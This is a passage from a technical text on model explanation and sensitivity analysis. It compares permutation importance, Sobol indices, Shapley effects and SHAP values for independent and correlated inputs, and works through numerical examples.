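Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of capital after ten years, 1.05x_1 + 10x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts in two investments. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. If the investor already holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital, so the first ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives local attributions and the contributions global attributions. A global attribution in their sense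 compares a single case with a baseline and does not average over an input distribution.

Local gradients are well suited to creating adversarial examples. An attacker who wants to change a classifier's output with the least visible alteration to an image needs to know which pixels change the score fastest, starting from the current image.

The remaining difficulty is how small a "small change" has to be. In the sine function at x_2 = 0, raising x_2 by 0.01 increases the output by 0.031, while raising x_1 by the same amount increases it by 0.01, so the gradient ranks the two correctly. But raising x_1 by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1, while raising x_2 by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. To find the size of change at which the ranking reverses, the analyst has to evaluate the function or its gradient at other points, because the gradient at a single point does not determine it.

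## Perturbation and Shapley scores when inputs are independent: theory

Perturbation methods evaluate a function at other points instead of differentiating it. When inputs are independent, permutation importance is a fixed multiple of the total index, so the two rank inputs identically. Shapley scores use similar evaluations but divide each interaction among the inputs involved, so a different input can rank first.

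### Permutation importance and the total index

To derive the permutation importance of input i, suppose that the prediction error is the mean squared error and that a deterministic model f is exactly right, so that Y = f(X). Before the analyst shuffles the input's column, the error is zero. Afterwards, each row keeps its other inputs but has a new value X_i′, which in a large data set behaves like an independent draw from the distribution of X_i. If X^(i) stands for the altered row, the permutation importance is

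PI_i = E[(f(X) − f(X^(i)))²]

Now fix the other inputs at some setting. Because the inputs are independent, X_i and X_i′ are two draws from the same distribution, whatever the setting. The outputs f(X) and f(X^(i)) are then independent, with the same mean and variance, and the expected squared difference between two such quantities is twice their variance. Averaging over the settings of the other inputs gives

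PI_i = 2 E(Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)) = 2 T_i Var(Y)

and therefore

T_i = PI_i / (2 Var(Y))

Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, credit this identity to a 2015 paper by Wei and co-workers. We can check it on the earlier examples. With two coins, tossing one of them again changes the outcome half of the time, so the permutation importance is 0.5. Dividing this by twice the outcome's variance of 0.25 gives a total index of 1. For 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2 with equally likely values, a fresh draw of x_1 differs from the old one half of the time, and the output then changes by 18 or by 2. The mean squared change is (18² + 2²)/4 = 82. Dividing by twice the variance of 50 gives 82/(2 × 50) = 0.82, the same total index as before.

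The factor of 2 arises because shuffling a column both removes its information and gives the model wrong values. If the analyst instead deletes the column and refits the best possible model, the error rises by only half as much.

The identity still holds when the outcome is noisy, as long as the noise has mean zero at every input. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, and Var(f(X)) replaces Var(Y). An inaccurate model is a bigger problem. If a network relies on an input that has no effect on the outcome, shuffling that input leaves the expected error unchanged, so its permutation importance is zero even though the network's output varies with it. To recover the network's own total index, the analyst has to compare the shuffled predictions with the original predictions, not with the observed outcomes.

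The identity also requires squared error, so it does not apply to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It does apply to a classifier's error rate, because the squared difference between two labels coded 0 and 1 is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

### Estimating the indices

The identity leads directly to a way of estimating total indices. The analyst draws two independent samples of N input vectors and writes them as matrices A and B, with one row per vector and one column per input. For each input i, the analyst then copies A and overwrites its i-th column with the i-th column of B, which gives a hybrid matrix A_B^(i). With three inputs, the rows (a_1, a_2, a_3) and (b_1, b_2, b_3) produce the hybrid rows (b_1, a_2, a_3), (a_1, b_2, a_3) and (a_1, a_2, b_3). After running the model on every row, the analyst computes

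T̂_i = (1/N) Σ [f(A)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v]² / (2 Var(Y))

where v numbers the rows. Jansen proposed this estimator in 1999, and Yeste and colleagues call it the best practice so far.

The same runs also give the first-order index. B and the hybrid matrix have only column i in common, so the mean product of their outputs exceeds the squared mean output by Var(E(Y | X_i)). B and A have no column in common, so the mean product of their outputs is just the squared mean. Subtracting one from the other gives

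Ŝ_i = (1/N) Σ f(B)_v [f(A_B^(i))_v − f(A)_v] / Var(Y)

T̂_i averages squares and cannot be negative, but Ŝ_i can come out below zero when the true index is small.

A, B and each of the d hybrids require N runs apiece, for a total of N(d + 2). Ten inputs and a sample of 1,000 require 12,000 runs. A small neural network completes them almost at once, but a simulator that takes an hour per run would need more than a year. Yeste and colleagues, who tested the identity on hydrological models, avoid most of these runs by training a fast machine learning model on a sample of simulator runs and shuffling that model's inputs instead. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the fast model matches the simulator.

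### Changing one input at a time

Each row of A is a random starting point, and each of its d hybrids changes one input from that point. The estimator uses N such points, but many modellers use only one, a reference point where every input has its nominal value. They move each input to its minimum and maximum while holding the rest fixed, which takes 2d + 1 runs.

*How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a cube. Changing one input by up to 1/2 from the centre reaches at most the middle of a face, never a corner, so all the points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25% when there are ten.

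Even this figure flatters the design, which explores only a cross of lines through the centre. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the sphere a very generous upper bound. The smallest convex shape that contains all the design points is far smaller:

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the sphere | Share inside the convex shape |
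|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |

Any finite sample of points has zero volume, so these volumes alone do not show that a ranking is wrong. The design's more serious fault is that it never moves two inputs together, so it cannot detect interactions. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, make an exception only for models that are proven to be linear. But additivity is enough if the analyst varies each input over its full range, because the output at the corners of the cube is then a sum of effects already measured.

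Saltelli and colleagues also suggest why the practice persists. A model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, and modellers tend to trust their reference point. If only one input changes, the cause of any change in the output is obvious. Following the economist Edward Leamer, they add that a full analysis may reveal an inconveniently wide range of possible results.

### Shapley effects

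Because total indices count every interaction in full, they can add up to more than 1. Shapley effects always add up to the output variance. They apply Shapley's rule, which averages an input's contribution over all orders of joining, to the variance that a set u of inputs explains together:

v(u) = Var(E(Y | X_u))

For independent inputs, v(u) is the sum of the variances of all the terms in the functional ANOVA decomposition whose inputs belong to u. Consider one such variance, V_23, as the inputs join in random order. It adds nothing until both x_2 and x_3 have joined, and then the later of the two receives all of it. Each is equally likely to be the later one, so each receives half on average. By the same reasoning, every member of a k-input interaction receives 1/k of its variance:

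Sh_i = Σ V_w / |w|, summed over all sets w that contain input i

Here |w| is the number of inputs in w. The first-order index counts only the term for input i alone, while the total index counts every term containing i in full. Since no variance is negative,

S_i ≤ Sh_i / Var(Y) ≤ T_i

An interaction has at least two members, so no input receives more than half of it. The Shapley effect therefore lies in the lower half of this range, or at the midpoint if all interactions are between pairs. As a share of the variance, it is at least T_i/d. An input with a Shapley effect of zero therefore has a total index of zero, and the analyst can hold it constant.

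Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, estimates all the effects with N(d + 1) model runs, without computing v for every set. The algorithm draws two random points, x and y, and a random order of the inputs. Starting at x, it switches the inputs to their values in y one by one and runs the model after each switch. After each run, it computes half the squared difference between the current output and f(x), and credits the change in this number to the input just switched. The credits from one walk add up to (f(x) − f(y))²/2, whose average is the output variance.

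### SHAP values

SHAP values apply Shapley's rule to one prediction, f(x). The value of a set u is the average output when the inputs in u have their values from x and the others vary at random, minus the overall mean. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, note that marginal and conditional replacement give the same value when inputs are independent. It is the sum of the decomposition terms f_w(x_w) for the sets inside u, so the argument about the last input to join applies again:

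φ_i(x) = Σ f_w(x_w) / |w|, summed over all sets w that contain input i

At (+1, +1), the terms of the function 5x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2 are 5, 3 and 4, so the SHAP values are 7 and 5. They sum to 12, the prediction minus the mean of 0. With (−1, −1) as a baseline, the Shapley values for the same prediction were 10 and 6. Both calculations use Shapley's rule, but they assign different values to the sets of inputs. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with certain desirable properties, and users of SHAP often cite this result. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* argues that the result does not apply, because methods that use the rule differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context, and so produce different scores.

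The terms of a single prediction, unlike variances, can be negative, so an input's SHAP value need not lie between its own term and the sum of all the terms that contain it. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that Shapley values with a baseline do lie within these limits if all the terms are nonnegative as the inputs rise. They also show that for a very small move from the baseline, an input's Shapley value is approximately the model's derivative with respect to that input times the distance the input moves.

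### A function with no single top input

Let x_1, x_2 and x_3 be independent standard normal inputs, and let

f = x_1 + 1.2x_2x_3

The decomposition has two terms, x_1 with a variance of 1 and 1.2x_2x_3 with a variance of 1.44, so the output variance is 2.44.

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Shapley effect, as a share of variance | 0.41 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
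| Permutation importance | 2 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Gradient at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total index ranks x_2 and x_3 above x_1, and the Shapley effect reverses that order. At the origin, the gradient is zero in x_2 and x_3, because the derivative with respect to each is 1.2 times the other. Changing one input at a time from the origin also fails to detect them, however large the steps, because their product stays at zero until both have moved. The average squared derivatives for x_1, x_2 and x_3 are 1, 1.44 and 1.44, which give the same ranking as the total index.

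The first-order index still correctly identifies x_1 as the best single input to measure, but it does not identify the best pair. Learning x_2 and x_3 together would remove 59 per cent of the variance, compared with 41 per cent for x_1 and either of the others.

Analysts who already have SHAP values for many predictions often want to turn them into a global ranking. In this example, the SHAP values are x_1, 0.6x_2x_3 and 0.6x_2x_3, and their variances are 1, 0.36 and 0.36. The Shapley effects before dividing by the output variance are 1, 0.72 and 0.72. The results differ for x_2 and x_3 because a SHAP value contains 1/k of each k-input term, and taking the variance squares this fraction. The rest of the output variance comes from the covariance between the SHAP values of x_2 and x_3.

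Two other calculations do recover the Shapley effects. When inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its SHAP value and the prediction. For x_2, this is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the other method, which squares the value of each set of inputs before applying Shapley's rule to a prediction. The squared values average to Var(E(Y | X_u)) over the input distribution, so the resulting scores average to the Shapley effects.

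A common summary, the mean absolute SHAP value, is 0.80 for x_1 and 0.38 for each of the others. Here it agrees with the Shapley effect about the top input, but this depends on the coefficient. If c replaces 1.2, then x_2 and x_3 overtake x_1 at a different point on each measure:

| Measure | x_2 and x_3 rank above x_1 when c exceeds |
|---|---|
| Total index or permutation importance | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 1.41 |
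| Variance of SHAP values | 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2.51 |
| First-order index | never |

When c = 1.8, for example, x_2 and x_3 have larger Shapley effects than x_1, but x_1 ranks first in both summaries of the SHAP values.

### Reporting interactions separately

The additive function x_1 + 0.85x_2 + 0.85x_3 has almost exactly the same Shapley effects as f, so the two functions cannot be told apart from those three effects alone. Yet learning x_2 alone removes 29.5 per cent of the variance of the additive function and none of the variance of f.

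A pairwise interaction index makes the difference visible. For two inputs i and j and a set u of other inputs, the quantity

v(u ∪ {i, j}) − v(u ∪ {i}) − v(u ∪ {j}) + v(u)

measures how much the pair adds jointly beyond what its members add separately. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the Shapley-Owen index, which averages this quantity over all sets u with weights |u|!(d − |u| − 2)!/(d − 1)!. If v is explained variance, the index for x_2 and x_3 is 1.44, or 59 per cent of the total, and the other two pairs score zero. If v is the value used for a single prediction, the index is 1.2x_2x_3. A positive index means that the two values reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they counteract each other.

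For f, a first-order index of 0.41 for x_1 and an interaction share of 0.59 for x_2 and x_3 describe the whole variance and show that x_2 and x_3 matter only together. Larger models are harder to summarise because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten inputs to nearly half a million for a thousand. Higher-order interactions also complicate the indices. A three-way interaction enters each of its three pair indices at half its value, so together they count it one and a half times. It takes less computation to report S_i and T_i side by side, then compute pair indices only for inputs where the two differ substantially.

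### What scores at one input can reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what users can infer from scores for a single prediction. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, which here may be an average over a baseline distribution. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For a model that adds up one-input functions, each input's score is therefore its own function's value at x minus that function's baseline value.

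Suppose a user wants to know whether a modest increase in one input would raise or lower the output. The user sees the scores but not the model, and uses some rule to choose an answer. The rule has one worst-case chance of being right when the true answer is "raise", and another when it is "lower". The theorem shows that these two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total the user would get by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

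The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near x and another way farther away. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* notes that neural networks easily meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

Three functions of one input show why the scores are not enough. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

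| Function | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75) | 1 | −2 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each function rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the output of one function, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. No rule based on the score can distinguish the three functions. Replacing the baseline with a distribution does not help, because changing a function away from x can give its average any value.

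This matters to an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help them get a loan, or to an engineer checking whether a model ignores an irrelevant input. The raw gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the three functions, but only for very small changes.

Two limits on the theorem make it less damaging to SHAP. It describes the worst case over a class of models, and a particular trained network may behave more regularly. It also concerns the scores at only one input. In the one-input example, the SHAP values at 1 and 1.1 differ by exactly f(1.1) − f(1), so comparing them answers the question. Running the model at both points answers it more directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of stating the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly.

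### Shapley values and logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a different objection, which applies to exact Shapley values even when all inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. They define an explanation as a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction, where removing any input from the set would lose that guarantee. An input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set. They argue that irrelevant inputs should score zero and relevant ones should not.

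Their example is a function of three binary inputs. If x_1 is 1, the output is x_2, and if x_1 is 0, the output is x_3. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only explanation is x_1 = 1 together with x_2 = 0. Although x_3 is irrelevant, its Shapley value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1) all three inputs are relevant, but x_1 has a Shapley value of 0.

Both numbers follow correctly from averaging the output over unknown inputs. When nothing is known, the expected output is 1/2. Learning that x_3 = 1 raises it to 3/4, because x_1 might be 0. Once x_1 = 1 is known, x_3 no longer matters, but Shapley's rule also counts the orders in which x_3 comes before x_1. At (1, 1, 1), learning x_1 after x_2 raises the expected output by 1/4, learning it after x_3 lowers it by 1/4, and the two cancel. Such cancellation cannot occur in a variance-based measure over the whole input distribution, where each of the three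 inputs has a total index of 0.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva found further cases in which an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes these cases to the Shapley rule's use of every possible set of inputs, and argues that some sets should not count. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the popular SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 predictions from small decision trees. The software ranked all the inputs correctly for only 113 predictions. These errors come from approximation, and are a problem even if one rejects their definition of relevance.

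In a later paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, two of the same researchers and a coauthor (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argue instead that Shapley's rule is sound and that the fault lies in the value assigned to each set. They consider a regression tree whose output is 1 whenever x_1 = 1. When x_1 = 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on x_2. At (1, 1), x_1 alone guarantees the output, yet its SHAP value is 0 and that of x_2 is 1/4. In the decomposition, the term for x_1 is +1/4, the term for x_2 is +1/2 and the interaction is −1/2. SHAP gives each input half of the interaction, which cancels the term for x_1. Reporting the three terms separately would have avoided the misleading zero.

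Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average output with a test of sufficiency. A set has the value 1 if its inputs guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. On the three-input Boolean function, Shapley's rule then gives very different scores:

| Prediction | Input | Shapley value, average output | Shapley value, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | x_1 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| | x_2 | −3/8 | 1/2 |
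| | x_3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | x_1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| | x_2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| | x_3 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The sufficiency scores are consistent with relevance in every case, but they lose the sign of each effect and are harder to compute. For some restricted classifiers, ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time, while computing the sufficiency scores is NP-hard. The sufficiency scores also assign zero value to a set of inputs that fixes the prediction in 99 per cent of cases, so they suit a safety proof better than a description of typical behaviour.

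### Other rules for sharing

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, separate two choices that this dispute tends to conflate. The user first chooses a quantity to explain and a value for every set of inputs, then chooses a rule for sharing the total. Shapley's axioms govern only the sharing, and no rule can correct a badly chosen value. In their view, the only property a rule must have is that the shares add up to the quantity of interest.

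Many rules meet this requirement. One family, the Weber set, adds inputs in random order but allows some orders to be more likely than others. If x_2 comes before x_3 causally, an analyst can exclude the orders that place x_3 before x_2. In the function x_1 + 1.2x_2x_3, the variance shares of x_1, x_2 and x_3 then become 0.41, 0 and 0.59, because x_3 always joins after x_2 and is credited with all the variance from their interaction.

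Another family, the Harsanyi set, divides each separate term among its inputs using chosen weights. Shapley's rule uses equal weights. Il Idrissi and colleagues mention other weights designed for correlated inputs, but the choice matters even when inputs are independent. In the three-input example, x_1 ranks first under equal weights. If x_2 receives more than 69 per cent of the interaction, it overtakes x_1, although the function, the input distribution and the values of all the sets are unchanged.

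## What changes when inputs depend on one another: theory

Bigger houses have more rooms, people with high incomes tend to have more savings, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. When inputs depend on one another, an input can explain variation in the output even if the model ignores it, because it carries information about an input that the model uses. Importance measures differ in whether they count this indirect information, so measures that agree for independent inputs can rank dependent inputs differently.

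### Why the variance no longer splits

Let x_1 and x_2 be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The function f = x_1 + x_2 has variance 2 + 2ρ, and the covariance term 2ρ belongs to neither input alone. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, illustrate this problem for linear models with two overlapping circles. If ρ = 0.6, each input accounts for a separate 20 per cent of the variance, and the other 60 per cent lies in the overlap, where either input can explain it.

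Each first-order index includes the whole overlap, so S_1 and S_2 are both 0.8 and add up to 1.6. The total indices exclude the overlap. T_1 measures how much the output still varies once the analyst knows x_2, and knowing x_2 already narrows the range of x_1, so T_1 and T_2 are only 0.2 each. With independent inputs, a first-order index can never exceed the total index for the same input, but here it is four times as large.

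Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the general formulas. For f = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2,

S_1 Var(Y) = (β_1 + ρβ_2)²

T_1 Var(Y) = β_1²(1 − ρ²)

Correlation of either sign lowers the total index as a share of β_1². It can raise or lower the first-order index, depending on whether the two inputs reinforce or offset each other. For example, if f = x_1 + 2x_2 and ρ = −0.6, then S_1 is 0.02 and T_1 is 0.25. If the inputs were independent, a gap between S_1 and T_1 would mean that they interact, but this function has no interaction.

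The functional ANOVA decomposition also becomes ambiguous. For independent inputs, the term for x_1 is the same whether the analyst averages over all values of x_2 or only over those that occur with the given x_1. For f = x_1 + x_2 with ρ = 0.6, the first calculation gives the terms x_1 and x_2 and no interaction. The second gives 1.6x_1 and 1.6x_2, because each input predicts part of the other, so an "interaction" of −0.6(x_1 + x_2) must be added to recover f. In both versions the terms are correlated, so their variances do not add up to the output variance.

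In the extreme case where x_1 and x_2 are always equal, 2x_1, 2x_2 and any mixture of the two give the same outputs, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Iooss and Prieur review proposals for correlated inputs and conclude that none offers an agreed definition like the one for independent inputs.

### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Iooss and Prieur also analyse the simplest case in which the measures disagree. The model is Y = X_1, and the second input, X_2, does not appear in the model but has correlation ρ with X_1. The inputs are again jointly normal, each with variance 1.

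X_1 determines the output, so S_1 = 1. Given X_2, the expected output is ρX_2, which has variance ρ², so S_2 = ρ². The output's remaining variance is 1 − ρ² when X_2 is known, which is T_1, and zero when X_1 is known, so T_2 = 0. Shapley's rule averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can join. X_1 contributes 1 if it joins first and 1 − ρ² if it joins second, while X_2 contributes ρ² if it joins first and 0 if it joins second.

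| | X_1 | X_2 | X_1 at ρ = 0.6 | X_2 at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | ρ² | 1 | 0.36 |
| Total index | 1 − ρ² | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 1 − ρ²/2 | ρ²/2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

All six numbers are correct. The first-order indices are useful for deciding which inputs to measure. Measuring X_2 removes 36 per cent of the output variance on average, which may be worthwhile if X_1 is expensive or impossible to observe.

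Total indices help an analyst decide which input to do without when the others remain available. X_2 adds nothing to X_1, so its index is zero. Doing without X_1 leaves 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, rather than all of it, because X_2 partly predicts X_1. A low total index therefore guarantees less than it does for independent inputs. At ρ = 0.99, T_1 is only 0.02, yet fixing X_1 at a constant in the model would remove all variation from the output. Low total indices also do not justify discarding several inputs at once. In x_1 + x_2 with ρ = 0.99, each input has a total index of 0.005, but the two together account for all the variance.

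The Shapley effects suit an analyst who wants shares of variance that add up to 100 per cent. They do not show how much variance measuring an input would remove, or whether the model uses that input. Iooss and Prieur recommend them for factor fixing, arguing that an effect near zero rules out a contribution through interaction or dependence. But Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, point out that if a model uses only one of d perfectly correlated inputs, that input receives 1/d of the variance. With 100 such inputs, each receives 1 per cent, so near-zero effects do not justify fixing all of them.

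With two inputs, the Shapley effect always lies halfway between the first-order and total indices, but with three it can lie outside the range between them. Iooss and Prieur show this for x_1 + x_2x_3, where x_1 and x_3 are correlated. If the squared correlation is 0.5, the first-order and total indices of x_3 are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

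When inputs are dependent, perturbation and SHAP scores depend on how the analyst replaces an input's values. The replacement can be marginal, as in ordinary shuffling, or conditional, with values drawn to fit the other inputs.

In the model Y = X_1, shuffling X_1 produces a mean squared change of 2 in the output, whatever its correlation with X_2. Dividing by twice the variance gives 1, which no longer equals the total index when the inputs are correlated. If the analyst instead redraws X_1 from its distribution given X_2, the mean squared change at ρ = 0.6 is 1.28, and half of this is 0.64, the total index. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that conditional redrawing recovers the total index in general, and shows that deleting the input and refitting the best possible model gives the same number.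 In this example, the best prediction from X_2 is 0.6X_2, with a mean squared error of 0.64.

Marginal and conditional replacement can rank the inputs in opposite orders for a single prediction. At the point (1, 2), the model Y = X_1 predicts 1, against a mean of 0. Marginal replacement gives X_1 a SHAP value of 1 and X_2 a value of 0. Conditional replacement gives X_2 a value of ρx_2/2 = 0.6 and X_1 a value of 0.4, so X_2 ranks first even though the model does not use it.

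Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider such a result a mistake. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. Taller people tend to be heavier, but typing a larger height into a program does not change the weight in the next field. The entries cause the output, so the effect of an entry is how the output changes when someone sets that entry and leaves the rest alone.

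In causal inference, setting some entries to chosen values is called an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Janzing and colleagues show that the expected output after an intervention is the model's output averaged over the usual joint distribution of the other entries, which is marginal replacement. The other entries keep their dependence on one another and lose only their link to the entries that the analyst has set. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world.

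The original SHAP paper defined its scores by conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as a convenient approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate conditional replacement more closely. Janzing and colleagues also argue that marginal replacement was the right choice and that these changes made the scores worse.

Critics of marginal replacement object that it evaluates the model on inputs that do not occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Shuffling also produces unrealistic combinations that are less obvious. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3 per cent of real cases, but in 34 per cent of cases after shuffling.

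A model's predictions in such regions depend on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points where the outcome was x_1 plus a little noise and x_2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x_1. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes and predicts the mean outcome of the training points in each box. The forests' predictions correctly depended on x_1 alone where there were data. In the empty corners, they depended on both inputs, because the boxes covering those corners extended to the data in different directions. Some trees based their predictions there on points with a similar x_1, and others on points with a similar x_2.

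This can distort a whole ranking. In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch used a linear function of ten inputs and gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them correctly. With the correlation, forests and networks ranked the first two above three inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20 per cent larger. Linear regression kept the right order because a linear model extrapolates correctly when the true function is linear. Shuffling the inputs of the true function also gives the right order. The error therefore arises when a flexible model is evaluated at shuffled inputs where it had no training data.

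A defender of marginal replacement can accept these findings and still reject the conclusion. The fitted forest does respond to x_2 in the empty corners, so a score that reflects this describes the forest accurately, even if it is wrong about the process that generated the data. Someone testing how a classifier behaves under unusual or hostile inputs needs to know about such responses. But the score averages rare and impossible cases with ordinary ones, in proportions unrelated to how often the model will receive them.

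Hooker and Mentch recommend removing an input and retraining, shuffling it conditionally on the others, or distilling the model into a simpler one. Janzing and colleagues' objection applies to conditional shuffling of a single prediction's inputs, since this credits an input for the information it carries instead of for the model's use of it. Retraining has another problem, because it scores a new model that may rely on a substitute input the original ignored.

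Two models can agree on every real case and still differ elsewhere. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are always equal, and one model returns x_1 while another returns x_2. Marginal replacement gives all the credit to x_1 in the first model and to x_2 in the second. Conditional replacement splits the credit equally between the two inputs in both models. An auditor who wants to know which field a program reads needs the marginal scores. Those scores don't help a scientist learn about x_1 and x_2 from the data, because chance may have determined which model training produced.

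Fairness audits can need both marginal and conditional replacement. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. A lending model may ignore sex and still violate this criterion by using an input correlated with sex. Marginal replacement correctly shows that the model does not use sex, while conditional replacement can reveal the association between sex and the model's predictions. Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods together unless the methods target the same notion of irrelevance. The choice between marginal and conditional replacement also arises inside language models, where researchers can patch in activations from a donor input that matches the original.

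### Three ways to divide the variance

Shapley effects remain nonnegative and still add up to the output variance under any dependence between inputs, if this variance is finite. However, an input that the model ignores can receive a positive share. Researchers in sensitivity analysis call this "Shapley's joke".

When inputs depend on one another, estimating Shapley effects also requires sampling from their conditional distributions, which adds to the number of model runs. Iooss and Prieur therefore replace a slow model with a statistical approximation fitted to a few runs. On a standard test function with three inputs, an approximation fitted to 200 runs captured 98 per cent of the output variance and gave satisfactory Shapley effects. One fitted to 50 runs captured 78 per cent, and the accuracy of the effects fell rapidly as the approximation got worse.

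Proportional marginal effects keep shares that are nonnegative and add up to 1, but give nothing to an input that the model ignores. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, obtain them by changing how the inputs share the overlap. Shapley's rule splits it equally, whereas their rule splits it in proportion to what each input adds when the others are already present. For two inputs, this gives

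PME_1 = T_1 / (T_1 + T_2)

In the model Y = X_1, the total indices of X_1 and X_2 are 0.64 and 0, so X_1 receives all of the variance. With more inputs, the method still averages each input's contribution over the orders in which inputs can be added, but the probability of an order is inversely proportional to the product of the total indices of the growing sets along it. The total index of a set is the share of variance that remains when everything outside the set is known. Herin and colleagues prove that the largest group of inputs not needed to determine the output receives zero, and that every other input receives a positive share.

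The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. If X_1 and X_2 were identical, both total indices would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Close to this case, at ρ = 0.999, the method still gives all the variance to X_1, but only because T_1 is 0.002 and T_2 is 0, a difference that sampling error could easily hide. The method also requires total indices for all sets of inputs, so it saves no computation over Shapley effects. Herin and colleagues suggest reporting both. A positive Shapley effect and a proportional effect of zero identify an input that matters only through its correlation with others.

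Generalised functional ANOVA changes the decomposition instead of the sharing rule. It doesn't require all terms to be uncorrelated with one another, only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. No function of x_1 alone or x_2 alone can therefore explain any part of the interaction f_12, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated. This condition, known as hierarchical orthogonality, goes back to work by Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007.

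The decomposition of the product x_1x_2 depends on the input distribution. For independent standard normal inputs, the product is pure interaction. If the inputs have correlation ρ = 0.6 and x_1 is large, whether positive or negative, then x_2 probably has the same sign and the product is probably large and positive. The decomposition assigns this predictable part to the one-input terms 0.44(x_1² − 1) and 0.44(x_2² − 1). The interaction's share of the variance falls from 100 to 22 per cent, although the model's formula is the same.

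These terms exist and are unique only under certain conditions on the input distribution. Stone assumed that the inputs have a density on a bounded region and that this density stays above some positive number. In 2012, Gaëlle Chastaing and co-workers required only that the joint density never fall below a fixed fraction of the density the inputs would have if groups of them were independent. In 2025, Marouane Il Idrissi and co-workers extended the result to still broader distributions. Until recently, computing the terms meant solving a constrained optimisation problem with no explicit solution.

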